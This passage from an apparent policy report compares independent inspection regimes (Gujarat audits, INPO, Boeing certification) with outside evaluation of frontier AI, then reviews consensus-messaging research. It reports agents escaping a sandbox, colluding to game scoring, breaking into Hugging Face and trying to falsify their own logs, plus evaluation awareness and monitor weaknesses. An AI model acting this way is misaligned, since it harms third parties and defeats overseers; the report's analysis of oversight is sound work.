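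The standard was also flawed. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, complained that Boeing and the FAA both considered the certification compliant, saying "it was compliant and people died" (AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). Boeing had assumed pilots would respond faster than they had been shown to. An inspector who only checks whether a company followed the rules will miss dangers the rules don't cover.

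### Companies that pay for one another's accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered INPO as a model for the oil industry. It reported that INPO sent teams of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. About a third of each team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection only.

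INPO graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president revealed all the grades to the chief executives of the 26 companies at a private meeting, where any executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why. A 5 triggered a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged safer plants less. A company that left INPO would have risked losing its insurance, and none had ever left.

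Nuclear executives cared about rivals' plants because another accident could turn the public against all of them. They also had a direct financial reason. Devanney, a blogger who considers INPO far more effective than the government regulator, argues that federal law made the plants one another's insurers, so each might have to pay for an accident elsewhere. Neither the rating agencies' customers nor PIP's competitors shared liability in this way, and Boeing's rivals could even expect to gain orders from its troubles.

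INPO was also willing to be harsh. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees had been sleeping on the job. INPO kept pressing the owner, and its concerns prompted the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to order a shutdown. An INPO panel then condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs. The process lasted until 1988 and required a regulator with the legal power to close the plant. The oil spill commission accordingly recommended self-policing only as a supplement to government regulation.

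The industry's record improved after INPO began work. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and according to the commission, the rate of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. No similar group of plants went without INPO, so nobody can say how much difference it made.

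It also missed things. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditors, called the corrosion the most serious safety issue at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island. A task force concluded in *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* that the owner, the regulator and the wider industry had all failed to follow up on earlier experience. The owner had also given the regulator information that conflicted with the task force's later findings. According to the NRC (2004), the regulator might have discovered the damage a few months sooner with the right information.

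INPO's report on Davis-Besse concluded that the plant had put production ahead of safety. According to Ideastream Public Media (2002), the public learned this only because someone leaked the report. INPO normally shows a plant's results only to company executives and site managers, though it tells the regulator about serious problems. Secrecy may make plant staff more candid, and it lets INPO put blunt criticism in writing. But people who live near a plant can't see its grade, so they have little evidence to base their trust on, even if INPO is reliable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has also questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

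### What an inspector seems to need

The best-supported condition is that the inspected firm should not be able to pick, pay or dismiss its inspector. The Gujarat experiment tested this directly, though only in combination with the other reforms, and the research on ratings also supports it. Someone should also check a random sample of the inspector's work. This need not cost much. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per factory, including cleaner equipment, and produced benefits of about $7,300.

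Only case studies support the remaining conditions, but the reasoning behind them is simple. Inspectors need some evidence that the company did not select, because otherwise the company controls what they learn. The standard has to cover the actual danger. A bad finding must have consequences that the company can't avoid, which usually requires a government with the legal power to back the inspector. Shared liability can strengthen those consequences, but only if companies expect to suffer for one another's failures.

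### Does independence cost expertise?

The strongest objection to strict separation is that the people who understand a complicated technology mostly work for the companies that make it. An outsider who has never run a reactor might inspect the paperwork and miss the problem. The oil spill commission thought government regulators were unlikely ever to match the oil industry's technical knowledge, partly because they couldn't match its salaries. INPO could match the nuclear industry's knowledge because it paid industry salaries and borrowed industry staff.

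The same commission praised the FAA's reliance on engineers employed by Boeing and other manufacturers as a good example of industry and government "sharing" experts. Six years later the FAA approved the 737 MAX. The commission's view had some basis, since major airline accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, even though flights had increased at least tenfold. Delegation did not prevent that improvement, and one failed certification does not prove that delegation is always a mistake. Stephen Dickson, who headed the FAA after the crashes, said the certification system was not broken but conceded that it could improve.

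Inspectors can be experts without being loyal to the company they inspect. Visiting inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) knew how to run a reactor but came from other companies. The US Navy separates roles within a single organisation. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy made one authority responsible for cost and schedule, another for approving designs, and a third for enforcing safety. No submarine certified under that system has been lost.

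Safety standards can end up weak when the experts who write them also have to defend their industry's interests, as happened in the oil industry. The American Petroleum Institute had the technical knowledge, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. One industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's proposed safety standards had come to express the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also took advice from its industry on standards, but it made the final decision itself, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

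Changing inspectors often can also waste what they have learned about a client. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as in finance. If an outside body made those assignments, auditors could gain experience without having to please the client to keep the job. The Gujarat reform did not reduce expertise, because it drew auditors from the same pool of licensed firms as the old system.

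## Who tests AI systems independently, and how far can their findings be relied on?

AI developers mostly decide which outsiders test a frontier model, how much those outsiders see and how long they stay, whereas factories under Gujarat's reformed audit system could not choose or dismiss their auditors. Developers became considerably more open during 2026, partly because their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers, and evaluators have since published findings that embarrassed developers. Such findings deserve a good deal of trust, but a report that an evaluator found nothing deserves much less, because a capable model may recognise the test and behave differently.

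### The evaluators in late 2026

Britain opened its AI safety institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Both test models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, often before release. Anthropic lists both among the organisations that have tested its models. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had also worked with both. It added that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates.

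Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot approve or block a model.

The private evaluators are smaller and more specialised. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures what AI agents can do unaided and reviews companies' own risk reports. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers do not want. According to its *Scheming research* page, in December 2024 several of six frontier models proved capable of scheming when Apollo strongly nudged them towards a goal. Transluce, another nonprofit, studies how models behave and builds tools for doing so. SecureBio covers biological risks, and Redwood Research has lent a researcher to METR's investigations. Goodfire, which examines the inner workings of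 models, and Faculty, owned by the consulting firm Accenture, are businesses.

METR initially tested GPT-4 and an early Claude model under confidentiality agreements that gave it no right to share its findings outside the companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says this work should not be called an audit, because METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation and nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect a release. A reader who knew only that an outside body had "tested" GPT-4 would have trusted the test more than METR did.

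### From access agreement to published report

Outside evaluators and the developer first agree on what the evaluators may examine, see and publish. The evaluators then run tests or read records and give the developer a private report. The developer marks what it wants removed, and the two sides negotiate before a public version comes out. METR followed a similar process with four companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

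That statement matters because readers cannot judge a deletion without seeing the deleted text. METR could judge the deletions in Anthropic's published report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, because Anthropic gave METR the full text. METR (2026) assessed both the report's argument and the deletions, including how much Anthropic had removed and whether its stated reasons were good.

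The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between "robustness" assessments, in which outside evaluators apply their own methods, and "confirmatory" ones, in which they examine how the developer ran its tests and whether those tests support its conclusions. Confirmatory reviews take fewer resources and can still lead to changes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk of a model automating AI research, then issued a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. But a confirmatory review starts from the developer's choice of questions, so both the developer and the reviewer may miss a danger that the developer never considered.

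How much an evaluator can learn depends on their access to the model. With the most basic access, the tester sends prompts and reads the answers much as a customer does, though perhaps with some safeguards switched off. This can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but it is a poor way to prove that it cannot, since a better prompt might have succeeded. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which makes their results less rigorous. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

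Testers can learn things from a company's internal records that they cannot learn by prompting its model. Training data and versions of the model saved partway through training can show whether the training rewarded cheating. Logs of what agents did for the company's own staff show how they behave in real work. Employees know which problems worried them and where to look. Researchers can also examine the model's internal computations for signs of what it represents but does not write down, although they are still studying how to interpret those signs.

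### What is a pass worth?

Suppose one frontier model in five has a serious flaw, and 95% of sound models pass a given evaluation. A pass is then more reassuring if fewer flawed models also pass.

If 20 of 100 models are seriously flawed and 30% of those pass an evaluation, six flawed models pass. If 76 of the 80 sound models also pass, six of the 82 passing models are flawed, or about 7%. A pass is therefore useful evidence, because it lowers the estimated chance of a serious flaw from 20% to about 7%.

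Now suppose that the flawed models can tell when someone is testing them and behave well until the test is over. If this evaluation awareness raises their pass rate to 90%, 18 of them get through. Then 18 of the 94 models that passed are flawed, or about 19%, and the pass has told us almost nothing. All these figures are invented, but the arithmetic works for any others:

P(flaw, given a pass) = 0.2f ÷ (0.2f + 0.8 × 0.95)

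where f is the share of flawed models that pass.

| Flawed models that pass | Chance of a flaw after a pass | Chance of a flaw after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 78% |
| 60% | 14% | 67% |
| 90% | 19% | 33% |

The middle row also applies to an evaluator who thinks flawed models are as likely as not to recognise the test. In the last column, awareness appears to make a failure less convincing too, because false alarms become a larger share of the failures. This matters less in practice, because an evaluator who sees a model do something dangerous can examine what it did and rule out most false alarms, whereas there is usually nothing to examine after a pass.

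A second evaluator helps only if its test can catch flaws that the first one misses. If a model passes two fully independent tests of the better kind, the chance that it still has a flaw falls to about 2%. If the flawed models that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance stays near 7%, for the same reason that adding experts who share a mistake helps little.

Nobody knows f for a real evaluation. Researchers can estimate it by deliberately training flaws into some models and counting how many pass. Suppose six out of 20 did. The estimate would be 30%, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%, and the chance of a flaw after a pass anywhere from 4% to 12%. Planted flaws may also be easier to catch than ones that arise by accident. Even so, a rough estimate would be more informative than reporting only that a model passed.

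*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) notes that joint research by Apollo and OpenAI has shown that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. This is the best argument for access to records of real work, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. But awareness does not always improve behaviour. In the best-documented incident so far, agents that knew they were being tested went to great lengths to cheat.

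### Six days at OpenAI

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. It then invited outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI asked them back twice and they spent six days there in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

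OpenAI had set the agents a benchmark of hacking tasks. The benchmark's designers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the required way, and agents with an impossible task started looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, organised joint projects to fool the scoring system, and divided up the work. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying to learn how the scoring worked more than to steal answers.

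METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false entries, all of them small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents were trying to get past a check on how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built one.

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR's review therefore describes how the agents behaved, but it cannot be used to judge whether OpenAI's security was adequate or whether OpenAI has fixed it.

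The extra visits changed the evidence considerably. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set would naturally show intruders. METR pointed out in its second private report that the data were incomplete. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. On the third visit, the investigators discovered that a recurring name in the messages, which they had taken for a stage in one of the projects, belonged to an agent. If the work had ended after two days, as planned, the published report might well have included that mistake.

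To see how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to a transcript. They concluded that their data covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. They could not rule out that agents had altered some records before anyone copied them. OpenAI had said that agents gained control of the relevant system by 19 July, and its copy of the messages dates from 20 July.

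The 1,300 transcripts were too long for anyone to read in full. Many ran to several million tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading without pause would need about 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them. The investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

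They were also running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and once described plainly malicious behaviour in a way that hid the deception. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. The investigators had few alternatives with so much material and so little time, but using a model to investigate an attack it had taken part in seriously weakens the report's findings about motives and deception.

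Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cites these problems as a reason to doubt the study. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI. The criticism is partly fair, but it draws on METR's own pages, which explain every one of these limits. Some findings also depend on the AI analysts more than others do. Two separate sources, the messages and the transcripts, show that hundreds of agents communicated and took part in an attack. METR's explanations of why they did so are interpretations, which it calls preliminary.

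OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's public report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. METR also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

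In a footnote to METR's report, the investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to keep a client had the same problem, though the auditor wanted fees and METR wants access for research. Refusing payment removes only part of a developer's influence over an evaluator, because the developer can still decline to invite it back. The UN Panel's brief on the incident drew on this investigation and so has the same limits.

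### What Anthropic and OpenAI then offered

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic described its arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), and OpenAI described its own on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

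Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. They include SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Only METR has the highest level, which the headline calls employee-level access. Six METR people have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

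OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and agreed separate terms with each. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements whose terms are best known.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or period | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
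| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, as a rule, model architecture | What OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Anything further, unless OpenAI agrees to a request |
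| Limits on publishing | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential information; conditions on using what staff say | Redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| May discuss the limits publicly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a general veto over these evaluators' conclusions. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. OpenAI may not ask Apollo to delete something merely because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI keeps a good deal of control. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

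The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more serious. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the ban and says that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. But about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published most of what it found about these agents. Pre-release tests would not have covered that model either. Apollo's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage appeared on 9 July, while the attack was developing elsewhere in the company, mainly among agents running a different model.

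OpenAI may ask outside assessors to postpone publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the public hears of them. This is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that a company's tests are poor, since publicity may prompt the company to improve them.

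METR's assignment at OpenAI is also narrow. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR proposed something broader. Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which looks more like technical support than outside checking.

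Critics have focused on the assessors' limited contact with OpenAI staff. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee who is not on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would probably make an employee with a complaint hesitate. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

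In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the partners and the research but argues that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. He also quotes former OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on the Hugging Face report and whom the company has since dismissed. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that outside auditors were still bargaining for small improvements in access after the chief executive had publicly promised much more. The researchers are in dispute with their former employer, but they know from experience what such an investigation needs. Transluce, which has no such dispute, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

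### Who pays?

METR is funded by donations and takes no fees from the companies it evaluates. Transluce is not accepting payment for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI will provide the computing power, equipment and office space. These rules keep a developer from directly paying an evaluator for a favourable report.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is different. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay the firm but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture's main business is helping companies and governments use AI, so it has a commercial interest, beyond its fee, in customers feeling confident about the technology.

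Anthropic holds that evaluators should own no shares in a developer and should not depend on it financially. A firm as large as Accenture may be financially independent overall, but the division that does the evaluations could still come to rely on one client. Anthropic's preference for pooled funding is sound but has not yet been put into practice. Even with pooled funding, someone other than the developer would have to choose the evaluator.

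Free computing power is a smaller worry, but it affects what an evaluator can do. METR's analysis at OpenAI depended on unusually high limits on its use of the company's models, and OpenAI raised those limits tenfold between METR's first visit and its last. A company that wanted a shallower investigation could have left the limits unchanged.

### What deeper access has turned up

METR and Redwood had tried out closer access at OpenAI before the Hugging Face report appeared. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the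 weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, while the public got a short summary. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Outsiders can be fairly confident that the monitoring system had flaws, because OpenAI accepted the findings, but they must take the company's word that the flaws are gone. METR's website says that one of its staff members also spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

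METR's most telling result came in November, from about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an AP story carried by Boston 25 News, reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI itself was responsible for much of the increase. METR had read both the public and private versions of the company's August risk report, and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

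This is good evidence that METR will contradict a company that hosts it, and it did so while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. No reader of the August report could have spotted the understatement, because only insiders had the documents that revealed it. But Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that this made METR's work harder to check, but defended the secrecy because the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Both reasons may be genuine, but the redactions still leave the public relying on METR's judgement about evidence the public cannot see or check, though that is better than relying on Anthropic's judgement.

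Outside evaluation has also missed problems. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its past cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases it found, in which a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Evaluators who only send prompts to a model could not have found these cases. The incidents also show that testing can itself cause harm if nobody checks that the test environment is isolated.

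Access has improved quickly. In 2023, METR needed permission to tell the public anything about its findings, and in the summer of 2026 it could not independently disclose the redactions in one of its reports. By October, it had won the right at Anthropic to publish without approval and to object publicly to redactions. However, METR has gained most of this access, and its staff is limited. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that METR's six evaluators at Anthropic work separately even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. This separation protects secrets but makes it harder for colleagues to notice if the embedded team is growing too close to the company.

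### Grading audits, licensing auditors and requiring both

At present, "independently assessed" can mean that outsiders spent a week prompting a system or months working inside the company. One proposal for auditing frontier developers would distinguish such assessments using four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of a particular system, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Auditors would have secure access to information that cannot be made public.

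Grading would stop a company from presenting a quick check as a thorough one, but the upper levels would be hard to reach. An auditor who claims to withstand deception has to allow for a model that recognises tests and, after July 2026, for agents that try to falsify their own records. METR could not fully rule out either kind of deception after six days with more than a thousand transcripts. A high grade awarded before good methods exist would do more harm than a low one, because people would rely on it.

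Another proposal is for governments to license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations. The state would set the results it wanted, and the licensed verifiers would work out how to check whether developers achieved them. Private bodies can pay higher salaries than governments and change their methods faster, which helps because tests of AI systems become obsolete within months. The state could also revoke a careless verifier's licence, a sanction that does not exist when developers simply choose their own testers.

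Illinois has gone further than any other American state in making audits compulsory. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers could then no longer end outside scrutiny by not inviting testers back. But AI systems change every few weeks, so an annual audit would miss a lot if auditors looked only at the current model. Its value will depend on whether they can also examine records from the rest of the year, including those of models the developer never released.

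Compulsory audits will bring auditors many more customers, and licensing will not stop them from competing for business by being lenient, just as official recognition did not keep credit rating agencies strict. A regulator could reduce this temptation by using methods tried in Gujarat. It would assign the auditors itself and have another team re-test a random sample of the systems they pass.

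## Does expert agreement or outside checking change what the public trusts?

Most people will never read a scientific panel's report or an audit of an AI developer. At best they will hear that experts agree, or see a label saying that somebody checked a product. In experiments, telling people that experts agree readily changes what they think scientists believe, but it changes their own beliefs only slightly and barely affects what they want governments to do. Labels on AI products have raised trust a good deal in some experiments and not at all in others. Warranted trust requires people to trust good systems more than bad ones, and few of these experiments test whether they end up doing so.

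### The gateway belief model

Consensus messaging is an attempt to change people's beliefs by telling them how much experts agree. The best-known message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, a figure many people underestimate. The psychologist Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed the gateway belief model to explain why correcting this underestimate might matter.

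In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, a message about scientific consensus first corrects a person's estimate of how many scientists agree. The new estimate then changes what the person believes about climate change and how much they worry about it, and both changes increase support for public action. The first step relies on a shortcut, the assumption that experts who agree are probably right.

Early support for the model came from surveys, in which people who thought scientists agreed also tended to favour climate policies. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, published in 2015, tested the model with an experiment, and *The Gateway Belief Model* repeated the test with 6,301 Americans and found the pattern the model predicts. But the researchers could randomly assign only who saw the message, not what people believed or how much they worried, so the last step,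 from belief and worry to policy support, remains an association. Someone who already leans towards climate action may both accept the message and support new policies, without one causing the other.

### A test in 27 countries

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* was preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods before analysing the results. It randomly assigned 10,527 people to three groups. The first read the 97% message, the second also read that 88% of climate experts agreed that climate change was a crisis, and the control group read neither. Beforehand, 72% of participants underestimated the 97% figure, and the average guess was about 85%.

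The researchers reported the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. If the message had no effect, d is 0 and the average reader of the message scores higher than half of the control group. The last column of the table converts each d into the share of the control group that the average reader outscores, assuming that the answers follow a bell curve.

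| Effect of the 97% message on | d | Share of the control group that the average reader outscores |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The study found weak evidence against any direct effect on support for action. This does not refute the gateway model, which predicts that the effect will shrink at each step. The message moved perceived agreement by 0.47 and belief in human causes by 0.10, so roughly a fifth of the change carried over. If a fifth of the change in belief then carried over to support, support would move by 0.02, which is what the researchers observed. They had about 3,500 people in each group but would have needed about 39,000 for an 80% chance of detecting so small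 an effect. They also did not measure all of people's beliefs beforehand, so they could not trace the effect from one step to the next. But the difference between 0.02 and zero matters little to a government that hopes one message will win support for a policy.

The participants were not typical of their countries. The researchers recruited them largely through social media, 68% had a university degree, and the Lebanese sample was nine people. Many participants already knew most of the information in the message, so it might have a larger effect on a less informed audience. Still, two earlier reviews that pooled many experiments found effects of similar size.

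### Do people really change their minds?

*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tests whether the large effect on perceived agreement arises only because people read "97%" and then type "97". Even assuming that every answer at or near 97% came from memory or a wish to please the researchers, it finds that the message made people's estimates more accurate. People who answered exactly 97% also said they were more persuaded, and changed their own beliefs slightly more, than people who gave another number.

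Chinn and Hart (2021), in *Effects of consensus messages and political ideology on climate change attitudes*, tested whether asking people sceptical of climate change for their views before showing them a message about the scientific consensus affected the results. The message raised their estimates of scientific agreement, but Chinn and Hart concluded that its overall effects on other beliefs and attitudes were probably an artefact of how researchers design such studies. People who answer the same question before and after reading a message can guess what answer the researchers hope for.

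Other critics argue that people reject evidence that threatens their political group's views, so a consensus message may fail with the people it is meant to persuade, or even push them further away. The 27-country experiment counts against the stronger claim, that the message pushes people away. It corrected estimates of scientific agreement slightly more among people on the political right, and more among those who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because they had started further from the truth. But correcting an estimate does little to threaten someone's political identity, since they can accept that 97% of scientists agree and still oppose a carbon tax.

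Most of these studies took place online or in a laboratory. In *Consensus Messaging Shifts Beliefs About Climate Change in a Field Experiment* (2026), research assistants instead read a script to 158 Americans on their doorsteps. Beliefs shifted there too, but a sample that small can give only a rough estimate of effects like those in the table.

### What people conclude about the scientists

If 97% of scientists agree, they may each have had the skill to find the truth independently, or they may share a bias. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) tested which conclusion Americans draw. They asked 2,545 people to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans cause climate change, and to rate their own belief and the scientists' skill and bias at each level.

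Among the 847 people who got no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on a 100-point scale. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists in the majority by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. At those rates, going from 50% to 97% agreement adds about 11 points of belief, 7 of perceived skill and 5 of perceived bias. Democrats and Republicans started from very different positions but changed their views in broadly similar ways.

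About a quarter of people believed less in human-caused climate change as expert agreement rose. This may be rational, since agreement proves little when experts copy one another or share an interest. When agreement went from 97% to 99%, 54% of people lowered their belief, but this is weak evidence that they were suspicious of near-unanimity. A two-point rise in agreement should add only about half a point of belief, so ordinary inconsistency in people's answers could make nearly half of them go down anyway.

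The other participants first read a paragraph about either the long history of climate science or the field's institutional checks on bias. The paragraph about history raised belief by about 2.4 points. The one about checks had no clear effect on belief, and neither did much to change how biased people thought the scientists were. That is discouraging for an AI panel that hopes its conflict of interest rules will persuade the public of its independence, though reading one paragraph is a weak test of what years of published declarations might do.

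### Consensus messages about AI

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (*Science Communication*, February 2026) applies the gateway model to AI in two preregistered experiments. Consensus messages led people to think that more scientists agreed. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness. Beliefs played a larger role when scientists seemed less able to work together, and hope played a larger role when they seemed more able to.

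These effects are indirect, so the evidence for the last steps of the gateway model has the same weakness as in the climate studies. An indirect effect can appear even when people who saw a message end up no more supportive overall than people who did not. A more important limitation is that the messages promoted AI that benefits society. Someone who wants more research on that may still doubt a developer's claim that a particular model is safe. The experiments show that the first step of the gateway model can work for AI, but they did not test whether expert agreement makes people believe a safety claim, or whether it should.

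Many AI safety questions have no equivalent of the 97% figure. The survey by Grace and colleagues showed that AI researchers are split on the risk of extinction, and an honest message would have to include that disagreement. In the 27-country experiment, adding the 88% figure about a climate crisis had no effect beyond that of the 97% message. People may have known it already, since their average guess was 84%, but the researchers also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to convince. A panel would do better to publicise narrower findings on which experts agree, such as the Safety Report's conclusion that criminals use AI in cyberattacks.

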